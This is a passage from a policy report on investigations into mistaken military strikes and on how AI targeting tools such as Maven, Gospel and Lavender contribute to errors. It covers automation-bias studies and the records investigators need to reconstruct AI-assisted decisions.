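On the same day, the military also announced that it had closed two cases involving Médecins Sans Frontières staff and sent two others to the military police. One of the cases sent to the police concerns the deaths of five-year-old Hind Rajab, six relatives and two paramedics. The other concerns 15 people, some of them medical workers, whom troops shot at Tel al-Sultan in March 2025. The military first said that the vehicles at Tel al-Sultan had approached suspiciously without headlights, but withdrew this claim when phone footage showed their emergency lights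 flashing, according to *Israeli military launches criminal probes into killings of Hind Rajab* (Frankel and Magdy, 2026).

Most cases never get this far.

| Stage, war in Gaza since October 2023 | Number | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents referred to the fact-finders by the end of July 2024 | At least 1,456 | +972 Magazine |
| Reviews completed by August 2026 | About 150 | IDF |
| Known criminal investigations that followed a review | 4 | +972 Magazine |
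| Soldiers indicted, in all types of case | 10 | Just Security |
| Soldiers convicted, in all types of case | 2 | Just Security |

The two convictions were for abusing detainees and for looting. No conviction over a strike is publicly known. The number of indictments may have risen since. On 3 November the Military Advocate General, Itay Offir, spoke of "a fair number" but gave no figure, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IDF indicted a 'fair number' of soldiers over Gaza conduct*. The newspaper also cited an earlier statement by Offir that the military had opened 150 criminal investigations related to the war, but Yesh Din's researcher could find only about 76 from public information. Either the military did not announce many of the investigations, or somebody confused the number of investigations with the 150 completed reviews.

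Indictments do not always lead to a trial. In March 2026 Offir withdrew the charges against soldiers accused of seriously abusing a detainee at the Sde Teiman base (Shany and Cohen, 2026, *End of the Sde Teiman Abuse Case*). The military has opened 57 criminal investigations into deaths in custody without charging anyone, according to Il Sole 24 Ore's *Israeli military investigations into deaths in Gaza*.

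In its defence, the military said in a statement quoted by The Independent that it examines every allegation of misconduct, whoever makes it. Its defenders can add that a low rate of charges would be expected if most of the strikes were lawful or honest mistakes. The US military charged nobody over the Kunduz hospital strike either. The 1,456 referrals in ten months of heavy fighting would also overwhelm almost any investigative body.

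Yesh Din objects that investigations after earlier, smaller wars had much the same result. Of 664 Gaza incidents that went to the fact-finders before October 2023, 41 led to criminal investigations and one to a conviction. The military's guidelines allow 30 days for an initial review, but the five cases announced in August took from about 17 months to nearly three years. Yesh Din believes the delay helps Israel, because it can tell the International Criminal Court that its own legal system is dealing with the allegations.

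The figures cannot establish that motive, but they make it hard to accept that the mechanism is quick, and speed was a large part of the reason for having it. It did, however, deal with the World Central Kitchen case in three days, when several friendly governments wanted an answer.

Secrecy is a separate problem. Anadolu Ajansı reports that in October 2026 the BBC identified 300 incidents of death or injury, in Gaza and elsewhere, that the Israeli military had said it would look into, and could find no published outcome for 254 of them. The Jerusalem Post reports that the military keeps most closed cases private for fear that international courts will misuse the details. This seems self-defeating, because Israel has to show some of its reasoning to persuade a foreign court that its investigations are genuine, and well-reasoned closures would be among its best evidence.

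### Commissions, compulsory powers and their limits

| | Hawija | Kunduz, 2009 | World Central Kitchen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main investigators | Commission appointed by the minister | Military police, prosecutors and a parliamentary committee | Military fact-finders, with an Australian review |
| First official account | Wrong | Wrong | Correct on responsibility, incomplete on causes |
| Time until officials acknowledged the main facts | Over four years | Nearly three months | One day |
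| Who could compel evidence | Parliament, but not the commission | The committee and the prosecutors | The fact-finders, from soldiers only |
| Consequences for individuals | None from the commission's report | Resignation of a minister and removal of two senior officials | Two officers removed, three reprimanded |
| Criminal charges | None | None | None |

Journalists, not official investigators, exposed the false accounts of Hawija and Kunduz. Independent commissions and parliamentary committees therefore seem poorly suited to revealing the truth early, because politicians usually create them only after somebody has discovered that there is something to investigate. They are better at establishing how a strike went wrong and who misinformed parliament. The Sorgdrager commission did this in more detail than the Dutch ministry had in the previous five years.

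Independence and legal power are also separate advantages. The Dutch commission was independent of the ministry but relied on it for evidence. The German committee could compel evidence but consisted of politicians with a stake in the result. Binskin had no formal powers and no role in the Israeli system, but got good access because Israel wanted to keep Australia's goodwill. An independent body that could question witnesses under oath would probably do better than any of them, but none of the three countries tried one in these cases.

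The German rule that lets a quarter of the committee start an inquiry is the feature most relevant to the Minab strike. Under a similar rule, the 25 senators who wrote to Hegseth in July could have focused on what to ask rather than on whether they would get a reply. But members would also open more inquiries for partisan reasons, perhaps many in a closely divided Congress.

These cases support only a limited comparison. The Dutch and German inquiries each concerned one strike involving a small contingent in a US-led coalition, while Israel has to deal with well over a thousand incidents from its own war. The World Central Kitchen case is also unusual among the Israeli incidents because most of the victims came from countries friendly to Israel. Findings within three days are unlikely when a strike hits a Palestinian family's house by mistake.

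Dutch and German governments also depend on parliamentary support, so a minister who misleads members can become too politically damaging to keep. Hegseth needs the President's confidence to stay in office, and Congress could remove him only by impeachment. A German-style inquiry would give Congress more evidence, but a Secretary of Defense would not have the same reason as a Dutch or German minister to resign over it.

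## How AI tools enter the targeting process and its errors

In their published findings, investigators blamed people and procedures for the Hawija strike, the 2009 Kunduz bombing and the strike on the World Central Kitchen convoy. None of these findings, as reported, includes a role for AI in choosing the target. US investigators now have to consider software as well. The military's main AI decision-support tool (software that finds, ranks or describes possible targets for people who then decide) is the Maven Smart System. In September 2026 a Pentagon official put the number of users at more than 100,000, about twice as many as in January (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

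### What Maven does

The name Maven refers to both a Pentagon programme and a related software system. The Pentagon began the programme, Project Maven, in 2017 to reduce the time its staff spent watching drone video. Contractors trained algorithms on large numbers of images to mark vehicles, buildings and people in new footage, a technique called computer vision. Google was the original technology partner but withdrew in 2018 after protests, and Palantir, a data-analysis company, replaced it (Shabibi 2026, *Maven's dawn*). The Maven Smart System is the Palantir software in which staff see these detections alongside other data.

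Cameron Stanley, the department's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated the software in March 2026. DefenseScoop's *DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition* (2026) describes how the software processes a target. When the user clicks on an object in an image, such as a truck, the software records a detection. The detection then enters a workflow, where the software proposes courses of action and helps staff choose a suitable weapon. The software's map combines data that staff once looked up in eight or nine separate systems.

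Much less is publicly known about how Maven ranks candidates, or whether it drafts the written part of a target folder. A language model could help with both, since they largely involve summarising and comparing text. Airwars' *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) reported in March that Maven used Anthropic's Claude. The Pentagon had just designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to remove safeguards against surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The New York Times reported that Claude's role was limited. It isn't clear which language models Maven has used since.

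AI's role in targeting is easy to overstate. A former senior defence official told DefenseScoop that people who watched Stanley's demonstration wrongly concluded that AI was running the war with Iran. The official called the video an "extended Palantir commercial".

Maven is becoming permanent. By March the military was using it in every regional command, according to Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026). On 9 March Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make it a programme of record, with its own line in the defence budget, by the end of September. Palantir's contract had already grown from $480 million to a ceiling of nearly $1.3 billion. By August the department had a new programme director, though some sources questioned the programme's early effects, according to DefenseScoop's *Pentagon appoints new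 Maven Smart System program director* (2026). The department does not appear to have announced whether it met the September deadline.

Permanent status could make mistakes less likely. In his memo, Feinberg promised "rigorous testing and evaluation standards", and Emelia Probasco, a researcher at Georgetown University, told DefenseScoop that the services tend to organise formal training only once a system becomes a programme of record. The services need that training. The official in charge of planning the U.S. Army's Maven training said early in 2026 that commands were receiving the software so fast that instructors had to hurry to keep up.

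### Where a person must approve

Under US doctrine a commander approves the list of targets, and Maven does not change that. But no published rule appears to state which steps inside Maven need a person's approval, or what that person must review before giving it. The department's directive on autonomous weapons requires human judgement over the use of force, but it governs weapons, whereas Maven proposes targets for people to consider. The working definition in the United Nations talks on autonomous weapons leaves a similar gap. It covers only systems that both select and strike a target, so software like Maven would fall outside a treaty that used it, according to Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026), a summary of a longer version of Shabibi's article.

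The lack of a detailed rule matters because "a human approved it" can describe very different amounts of work. The system would show an approval whether an officer just glanced at an icon and clicked or first opened the latest satellite image, read the reports behind the record and telephoned the analyst who wrote them.

The former official quoted in DefenseScoop's *Feinberg’s new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as ‘the cornerstone’ for CJADC2* (2026) worried that commands might start "doing targeting off of it" instead of having people review the targets the software suggests. The official did not claim that anyone was already doing this. The Pentagon declined to answer DefenseScoop's questions about Maven, citing operational security.

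### Gospel and Lavender

Israel's military used AI tools in Gaza, including Gospel and Lavender. Gospel searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that look like enemy targets and recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Aviv Kohavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said it could produce 100 targets a day, whereas analysts had previously found about 50 a year. Lavender lists men whom it links to Hamas or Palestinian Islamic Jihad.

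In 2024 six Israeli intelligence officers described Lavender to +972 Magazine and Local Call. They said that it had at one point listed as many as 37,000 men, and that the military approved its wide use after checking a sample and finding about 90 per cent of the entries correct. If that sample was representative, about 3,700 of the 37,000 were listed by mistake. One officer reported spending about 20 seconds on each target and adding nothing except "a stamp of approval".

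The Israeli military denied using an AI system that identifies terrorists or predicts whether someone is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, also doubt reports that reviews lasted seconds. They think the real issue was how much confidence in a match Israeli commanders required, citing later reporting by The Washington Post.

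These accounts may conflict less than they appear to, because a directive describes what analysts should do and the officer was describing what he did. If commanders accepted matches with a known error rate of one in ten, a longer review by a junior analyst might not have changed much unless the analyst had another source to consult.

### How errors get in

Most of the kinds of error that can lead a military to approve a wrong target existed before AI. AI mainly changes how often these errors happen and how hard they are to notice.

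Outdated records are the clearest case. In 1999 a US aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Planners, working without AI, had meant to hit a Yugoslav arms agency, but the databases they used to check the location still listed the embassy at its old address. The reported error at Minab also began with an old database entry. Software that draws on such a database can show the same wrong label to every user at once. It could also compare the label with a recent satellite image, which apparently nobody had done by hand.

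Computer vision adds its own errors, which depend heavily on the terrain. The first Maven models had a detection accuracy below 30 per cent in unfamiliar terrain, and sometimes below 10 per cent, according to the journalist Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, as relayed by Bot Mutiny. Airwars reports a similar figure for deserts like western Iraq's, and lists snow, thick foliage and decoys as other difficulties. Such percentages are hard to interpret without a definition of accuracy. They could mean that a model misses seven trucks in ten, which would leave enemy vehicles undetected, or that it is wrong about seven in ten of the trucks it marks, which could present farm vehicles to a planner as possible targets. Later models are presumably better, but the department hasn't published figures that would let outsiders check.

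A targeting model also needs training examples of what is not a target. Gospel reportedly lacked them because the Israeli military had discarded its records of places that analysts had examined and decided were not targets. People misclassify things too, as the drone crews did in the 2021 Kabul strike.

When software merges records, it can separate a fact from the reasons to doubt it. For example, a 2014 report might describe a building as "possibly" a barracks, while the map shows only an icon and the word "barracks". A user would have to find the original report to see the date and the doubt. *Maven is becoming the Pentagon’s everything app* (Croxton, 2026) reports that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" other systems. A warning missing from Maven's display may therefore not appear anywhere else that staff look. Offices also lose warnings without AI, as reportedly happened to the analyst's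 note about the Minab school.

Good software could track the sources of information better than a busy office does. Airwars reports that the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which ran Project Maven's algorithms, has a standard label for AI-generated intelligence products. But the label helps a planner only if it remains after another program combines the product with others.

Planners may also be tempted to treat a building's high position on a ranked list as a check. A model might score a building at 0.95 because it resembles known barracks, or because an old record lists it as one. Neither reason establishes who uses the building now. If the score came from the record, a planner who sees both may mistake them for two independent sources. Planners can make this mistake without a computer, and reviewers who repeatedly confirmed the Minab entry may have done so, but a score with two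 decimal places probably looks more like a measurement than a colleague's initials do.

Finally, AI lets a headquarters find more targets without adding people to review them. A rushed headquarters will cut corners with or without AI, but in the past the number of targets that analysts could find helped limit how many others had to review. Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth, then head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, said that Maven could make 1,000 targeting decisions in an hour, counting both targets chosen and targets dismissed. He also said that a 20-person team using it had outperformed the cell of about 2,000 people that supported the 2003 invasion of Iraq. If those 20 people worked without breaks and split 1,000 decisions an hour among themselves, they would have 72 seconds to review each one.

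Real campaigns are slower than that. Stanley said that Maven had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days in Iran, or about 342 a day. Twenty reviewers working eight-hour days could have spent nearly half an hour on each. The number of reviewers and the number of candidates they rejected are not public, so it is impossible to say how long a typical review lasted. Half an hour is plenty of time to look at a recent picture of a school, but seventy-two seconds probably isn't enough if the reviewer also has to read the folder.

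### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. It can lead people to act on wrong advice or to miss a problem because no alert appeared. People defer to experienced colleagues in much the same way, so a useful experiment has to compare machine advice with human advice.

In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn examined automation bias among 9,000 adults in nine countries. They found that people who knew a little about AI were more inclined to defer to it than people who knew a lot, but that the bias did not simply fall as knowledge increased. This pattern resembles the overconfidence of beginners in other fields.

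Kahn and Horowitz then worked with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point to repeat the experiment on future officers. In May 2025, 236 cadets took part. The researchers compared them with 702 people from the earlier sample who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

Participants had to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. They completed five practice rounds and then ten real ones, in which part of the aircraft was hidden and they had 10 or 7 seconds to look. They gave an answer and, in most rounds, then received advice, some of it wrong, from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing. After receiving the advice, participants could keep their first answer or change it.

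Kahn and colleagues looked for automation bias in the five easier rounds, where participants could see enough to check the AI's advice themselves. Cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of the rounds with AI advice, and civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. These percentages understate the problem, because the totals seem to include rounds in which the AI was right. For rounds in which it was wrong, the estimated rates, adjusted for age, sex, skill and knowledge of AI, were about 8 per cent for cadets and 18 per cent for civilians.

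The cadets changed their answers about as often after advice from AI (6.5 per cent of rounds) as after advice from a person (6.1 per cent). Testing had a larger effect. They switched in 8.5 per cent of rounds when the adviser was described as well tested and in 4.6 per cent when it was not. Relying more on a well-tested adviser is sensible if the description is true, but the cadets had no way to verify it. Similarly, a planner told that a model has passed its tests may not know that the tests took place in different terrain.

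The cadets were also better at the task, getting 77 per cent of the practice rounds right. The civilians got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing between two options. The statistical model adjusts for this difference, but people who can't tell the aircraft apart have a fairly good reason to take advice. The civilians also took the test three years before the cadets, when most people had not yet used a chatbot. Kahn and colleagues argue that this should not matter much for identifying aircraft, which seems reasonable.

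They also worry about too little trust in AI as well as too much, because they found that both groups rejected correct AI advice about 45 per cent of the time. That figure is probably inflated, since it appears to count people whose first answer already matched the advice and who therefore had nothing to change. The researchers acknowledge that they cannot separate distrust of the AI from people's confidence in their own answers.

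Research outside the military has produced broadly similar findings. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of automation bias and four without. Five of the nine used paid online workers, who had no stake in the answer and earned more by finishing quickly. The bias was much weaker or absent when experts did tasks close to their real jobs.

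This result is mildly reassuring about trained targeting staff, but it does not show that the rate in a real headquarters would be 8 per cent. A cadet looking at ten aeroplanes in a 12-minute survey is not tired, has no commander waiting for the list and cannot kill anyone. The experiment also didn't test whether people miss problems when the software gives no warning. Kahn and colleagues cite a less reassuring finding from an earlier review, that people make more of these mistakes with a consistently very accurate tool than with one whose accuracy varies, which gives them more reason to stay alert.

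### How many wrong targets get through

A simple calculation shows why this matters. Suppose N targets reach the reviewers, a share e of them are wrongly identified, and the reviewers catch a share d of those errors. The number of wrong targets that pass is then

N × e × (1 − d).

If 2 per cent of 1,000 targets are wrong, there are 20 wrong targets. Two of them pass review if reviewers catch 90 per cent of the errors, and eight pass if reviewers catch 60 per cent. These percentages are invented because no military has published real ones, but the same calculation can be applied to the 13,000 targets that US forces struck in Iran.

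| Targets (N) | Wrongly identified (e) | Errors caught (d) | Wrong targets before review | Wrong targets that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2% | 90% | 20 | 2 |
| 1,000 | 2% | 60% | 20 | 8 |
| 13,000 | 2% | 90% | 260 | 26 |
| 13,000 | 2% | 60% | 260 | 104 |
| 13,000 | 1% | 90% | 130 | 13 |
| 13,000 | 1% | 60% | 130 | 52 |
| 13,000 | 0.5% | 60% | 65 | 26 |

A tool that halves the error rate also halves the number of wrong targets that pass review, as long as nothing else changes. But reviewers may relax because the tool is usually right. For 13,000 targets with an original error rate of 2 per cent, reviewers who catch 90 per cent of errors let through 26 wrong strikes without the tool. If the tool halves the error rate but reviewers catch only 60 per cent of errors, the number rises to 52. At that catch rate, the tool would have to cut the original error rate to a quarter to keep the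 number at 26. If it only halves the error rate, reviewers must catch 80 per cent of errors to keep the number at 26.

Attacking more targets can also cancel the benefit of better software. If the software halves the error rate and commanders respond by attacking twice as many targets, the number of mistaken strikes stays the same. The share of strikes that go wrong falls, but people living near the additional targets might not consider this progress.

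The formula treats errors as independent, but one neglected section of a database can contain dozens of wrong entries that all go undetected for the same reason. It counts an empty warehouse and a full school as one wrong target each. It also ignores civilians who die near a correctly identified target.

### The strike that killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi

On the night of 2 February 2024, US forces attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria after a drone killed three Americans at a base in Jordan. One of the strikes, in western Iraq, hit a parked car and killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student standing a few metres away. His brother identified the remains.

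Later that month Schuyler Moore, CENTCOM's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that machine-learning algorithms had helped find targets for the strikes. The Department of Defense later accepted that it had unintentionally killed a civilian that night, and al-Rawi's family received a letter of condolence dated 29 January 2025. In March 2026 Airwars and The Independent connected these facts and suggested that al-Rawi might be the first civilian any military had admitted killing in an AI-assisted strike.

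CENTCOM's response was confusing. A spokesperson first said that an internal investigation had found "no indication that AI was used at any point in the targeting process", then said that the command had "no way of knowing" whether this strike was one of the 85 that Moore had described.

The second statement greatly weakens the first, because an investigation that doesn't look for AI use won't find any indication of it. Airwars, which has reviewed hundreds of US civilian harm assessments, says they do not examine the technology used to select a target. Moore's remarks don't establish whether AI was used in this strike either, because she was talking about the operation as a whole. It is well established that a US strike killed al-Rawi, but whether AI helped to select that car remains unknown.

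Even the official number of deaths is slightly uncertain. Airwars' *Civilian Casualties* notes that a December 2024 US report admitted two civilian deaths on that date but did not say whether they occurred in Iraq or Syria. The review published the following summer accepted one casualty. The family says it received no money from the US military.

If AI did find the car, it may have identified the target correctly. Al-Rawi was a bystander, so the failure could have been in estimating who was nearby or in deciding to accept the risk. An inquiry limited to whether the algorithm recognised the target would miss either failure.

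A US raid in Syria in October 2019 may be an earlier case. According to Shabibi, who draws on Manson's book, special forces were attacking the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi when Maven detected a vehicle near the village of Barisha that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. A survivor named Barakat, who lost an arm, said he was on his way home from work at an olive press with the two friends who died. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

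AI's role is better documented at Barisha than in al-Rawi's case, but the US military has not accepted that it harmed civilians there. The software seems to have worked, since there really was a vehicle. If Barakat is telling the truth, the fatal mistake came when somebody with very little time to think concluded that the people in it were a threat.

### Whether AI can reduce civilian harm

Supporters of these tools reasonably argue that they can catch errors people miss. People who watch screens for 16 hours get tired and miss things, as Stanley pointed out, and sometimes they miss children. A program can compare thousands of old database entries with new satellite images overnight and send the doubtful ones to a person. This would raise d in the formula if somebody acted on the warnings.

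People can also do harm by ignoring a machine. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Kahn and colleagues write that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

Software might also help planners see who is in danger. An Israeli military official said in 2023 that an algorithm estimated how many civilians were still in an area and displayed the estimate as green, yellow or red. No public evidence shows how accurate the estimates were. The scale of the destruction in Gaza is a reason to doubt them, but it isn't conclusive, because commanders could have had accurate estimates and still accepted the risk to a large number of civilians.

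Palantir told Airwars and The Intercept that Maven's technology was critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war". The best available test of such claims comes from Somalia, where US forces began using Maven's algorithms in December 2017. Bot Mutiny gives Airwars's figures on alleged US strikes there for the two years on either side of that date.

| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
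|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Much of the increase in deaths came from the larger number of strikes, but the rate also rose, from about 39 deaths per 100 strikes to about 52. Shortly before Maven arrived, President Trump had declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities, which loosened a rule that required near certainty that no civilians would be harmed. Commanders of lower rank than before could also approve strikes. Either change could explain the higher rate without AI, and Shabibi accepts that AI's role is almost impossible to isolate while the Pentagon keeps secret which strikes used it.

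The Somali figures are weak evidence against the claim that Maven made strikes safer, though they don't show that it caused any deaths. A large improvement should have been visible even with looser rules. But the early models were poor, and the current ones may do better.

Nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether a tool that compares target folders with recent images helps staff catch errors. The department could run one without much difficulty. It could give trained targeting staff a set of old folders, some with known errors, and let half the staff use the tool. It could then count the errors each group caught and measure how long each took. The department could publish the percentages while keeping the folders secret.

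## What investigators need to reconstruct an AI-assisted decision

CENTCOM has given no clear answer on whether AI helped to select the car that Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi died beside. Its files may not contain the answer. The Department of Defense's 2023 instruction requires commands to archive accurate data about their operations as far as practicable and to keep a minimum set of facts on each civilian-harm case. These facts include the munitions, the units and platforms, and whether the targeting was deliberate or dynamic, but not the software. A command could therefore comply fully and still not know two years later whether a program had proposed the target. The law of war doesn't require commands to record the software either, because it doesn't specify what types of evidence an investigation must collect, as Just Security's *Investigating Misconduct in War Is Already Difficult* points out.

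### The records that matter

To judge whether a tool contributed to a mistaken strike, an investigator needs to know what information the tool received, what appeared on the screen and what people did next.

| Record | Question about causation |
|---|---|
| Input data, with dates | Was the information already wrong when it reached the tool? |
| Model and software version | Which program produced the result, and had a recent update introduced a fault? |
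| Settings, such as the minimum score for listing a target | Would the building have appeared under the usual settings? |
| Output and confidence score | Did the tool make a new error or repeat an old one? |
| Warnings displayed or suppressed | Could the user have seen that something was wrong? |
| What the user opened, and for how long | Did the user check anything beyond the tool's summary? |
| Edits | Did a person add an error, or delete a word such as "possibly"? |
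| Approvals | Who relied on the result, and what was on the screen at that moment? |

Investigators can easily misread the age of input data unless each record has at least two dates, one for when the information was collected and one for when the record was last edited. If a reviewer in 2026 reconfirms a 2014 label without looking at a newer image, the record gets a 2026 date, and software that sorts by that date will treat the old information as current.

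A system's settings can conceal a human decision. Suppose a headquarters normally lists buildings that score above 0.9, and somebody lowers the threshold to 0.7 to produce a longer target list. A building that scores 0.75 then appears on the list, even though the model and the reviewer have both worked as usual.

Viewing time is probably the weakest evidence in the table. A user who kept a file open for five minutes may have been reading it carefully or talking on the telephone. A record showing that the user never opened the satellite image is more informative, though the investigator would have to check that the user hadn't seen it in another system.

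In a 2026 checklist, the Investor Alliance for Human Rights asks technology companies whether their logs include the data used, the model version and the decision thresholds. *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, goes further, calling for records of decisions by operators, commanders and legal advisers in a form that outsiders could review. These records would include the reason for an approval, which a log of clicks lacks, though people under pressure might paste in the same reason every time.

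### Why reconstruction can fail

The tool may have changed since the strike. A draft of the House Armed Services Committee's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* sets a goal of making new AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release, so several models could be introduced and replaced during one long investigation. The Yeshiva World's *Targeting Overhaul* (2026) also reports that CENTCOM has tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence since the Minab strike. An investigator who tested the current arrangement would therefore be testing one that CENTCOM had already tried to fix. The House draft would create a registry of version histories, which would help to identify the old model. To rerun it, an investigator would also need a working copy, the old settings and the data as it stood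 on the day of the strike.

Even the right version of the model may not reproduce the original result, because language models often give different answers to the same question. If an investigator runs the model 100 times and it calls the building a barracks in 60 of those runs, the investigator learns how unreliable the model is but still needs a saved copy of the original output to know what the reviewer saw.

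Logs may also be missing or unhelpful. Engineers often design them to diagnose crashes, so a log might record every login but not the images a user opened. European law, which exempts military systems, requires high-risk civilian AI systems to log events automatically. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) argues that a provider could comply and still be unable to identify which retrieved document or model step determined a contested decision. Identifying the cause is harder when one program passes its results to another. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) therefore calls for transparency about each layer of a system and about the layers combined.

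The evidence may be spread over several classified systems, as it reportedly was at Minab, where an analyst's note was in a tool that wasn't connected to the target database. An investigator might need separate permission to see the database, the imagery, the chat messages and the targeting software, and then need to match entries that list the same target under different numbers. If two systems' clocks differ by half a minute, a warning that came before the approval can appear to have come after it.

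Vendors may regard the design of a model as a trade secret, and an Army investigator cannot order a contractor's employees to testify. The department can solve much of this by requiring access in the contract, but it has to do so before an incident occurs.

An investigating officer without technical training may not know to ask about a threshold, or may accept that a model was "95 per cent accurate" without asking where it was tested. A technical assistant can help, but will have a stake in the findings if the only people who understand the system work for the vendor or the office that runs it.

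### What logs offer that memory doesn't

A decision made by telephone can be even harder to reconstruct, because two analysts might agree on a target in a short call without writing down what either had been looking at. Weeks later, an investigator would have to rely on their memories, which may have changed since they learned that children had died. A heavy workload makes this worse, since somebody who reviewed dozens of targets in a day is unlikely to remember one ordinary-looking building. CENTCOM's former commander, Michael Kurilla, said the command had built a system able to handle more than a thousand targets every 24 hours, ABC 17 News reported.

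A good log preserves the time and content of each step. It also lets an investigator compare one review with thousands of others, which would be impossible with unrecorded calls.

Most of the questions in the table above concern an AI model's inputs, outputs and users, which investigators can examine without knowing what happens inside the model. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, describes AI planning tools as a black box whose decisions are almost impossible to understand, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. This may be true of a model's internal workings, but investigators can't directly observe a human planner's reasoning either.

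### An invented case

Suppose a database lists a building as a vehicle depot in a record from 2014. In 2021, a charity turned the building into a clinic. A targeting tool retrieves the record, gives the building a score of 0.91 and places it in a queue of 60 targets. A reviewer opens the entry at 14:06:10 and approves it at 14:06:51. A missile hits the building and kills patients.

The 41 seconds establish very little, although they look damning. The reviewer may have ignored an obvious warning, or there may have been nothing on the screen to check. Other log entries would help investigators distinguish between the possible faults.

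| Fault | Log entries that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Data | The tool received "depot, 2014" and displayed exactly that. None of the sources connected to it held anything newer. |
| Software | A 2025 report describing a clinic reached the tool, but the program discarded it or attached it to the wrong building. |
| Interface design | The program produced a warning about old data but placed it behind a tab that most reviewers never opened. |
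| Careless reviewer | The warning covered the main screen and the reviewer had time to act on it, but dismissed it. Colleagues usually investigated such warnings. |

The database record is wrong in all four situations, so an investigator who finds that error should keep investigating. There may be more than one fault.

Investigators should compare the reviewer's conduct with that of colleagues. If 46 of 50 reviewers dismissed the same kind of warning, design, training or workload is a more likely cause than this reviewer's character. If only three did, carelessness becomes more plausible. Investigators should also examine the deadline. A commander who wanted all 60 targets reviewed in 40 minutes had allowed 40 seconds for each, and the reviewer took 41. The pace of work may then have been the main problem, but a log of the reviewer's clicks would not include the commander's order.

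### Replaying the case

An investigator with a working copy of the tool can rerun the case, changing one thing at a time. If the tool stops proposing the clinic as a target after the investigator corrects the record, the old data caused the proposal. If an earlier version of the software handles the same data correctly, an update probably introduced the fault.

It is harder to replay the human part. The investigator could recruit 20 trained reviewers who have not heard of the strike, and hide the clinic among other targets. Ten would use the tool, and ten would use the original records and ordinary intelligence sources. Let *a* be the share who wrongly approve the clinic with the tool, and *b* the share who do so without it. If the replay matches the real conditions, the probability that the tool made the difference to a wrong approval is at least

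(a − b) / a.

If seven of the ten approve the strike on the clinic with the tool and two of the ten approve it without the tool, the estimate is (0.7 − 0.2) / 0.7, or about 0.71, so the tool more likely than not made the difference. If five of the ten had approved it without the tool, the estimate would be 0.29. The estimate exceeds one half when the tool more than doubles the rate of wrong approvals.

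Twenty people are too few for much confidence. Even if the tool had no effect, chance would produce a gap as large as seven against two about 7 per cent of the time. More reviewers would reduce that problem, but participants would still know that nobody will die, and they may suspect a trick. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that simulations can only partly assess AI systems. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that a proper test has to cover the model, data, interface, operators, command structure and pace of operations together. A replay in a quiet room leaves out at least the pace of operations.

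The result also describes reviewers in general, so it cannot prove what this reviewer would have done. A replay that begins with the review cannot establish whether the clinic would have reached the queue without the tool. Planners working by hand might have started from the same database, or they might never have considered a minor depot.

If the building was already on an older list that people had compiled by hand, the strike might have gone ahead without the tool. Even so, the reviewer may have approved the target only because of the tool's score. An investigator who asks only whether the strike would have happened without the tool would miss that contribution.

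### US requirements and proposals

In 2020, the Department of Defense adopted a principle that its AI should be traceable, with auditable methods and documentation. The principle does not specify which details of a targeting decision to save or for how long. The directive on autonomous weapons, last updated in 2023, does not specify this either, at least for tools like Maven. Defense One (2026) reported that the department's January 2026 AI strategy placed "responsible AI" among the "blockers" to data sharing. The strategy does not necessarily cancel the 2020 principle, but it gives officials little encouragement to spend money on audit trails.

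A Biden-era memorandum on AI in national security provided for independent evaluation, but agencies could waive its safeguards. Tech Policy Press' *The Good, Bad, and Really Weird AI Provisions* calls the memorandum's future uncertain. Australia's March 2026 defence policy on AI contains principles but no operational standard yet, according to The Cove, an Australian Army website.

Members of Congress have proposed several remedies, and most of them remain proposals.

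| Measure | What it would add | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 defence act, section 1513 | A security framework for AI that covers incident reporting | Law |
| 2026 defence act, section 1507 | Protection for certain teams that support operational testing | Law |
| 2027 House bill, section 1501 | A department-wide programme for reporting AI incidents | Passed the House in July 2026 |
| 2027 House draft, section 1513 | Traceability rules for targeting software | In the committee's version |
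| Gillibrand bill | Logs that are good enough for an investigation | Referred to committee in June 2026 |
| Coons–Reed bill | Realistic testing and checks for changes in input data | Proposed in June 2026 |

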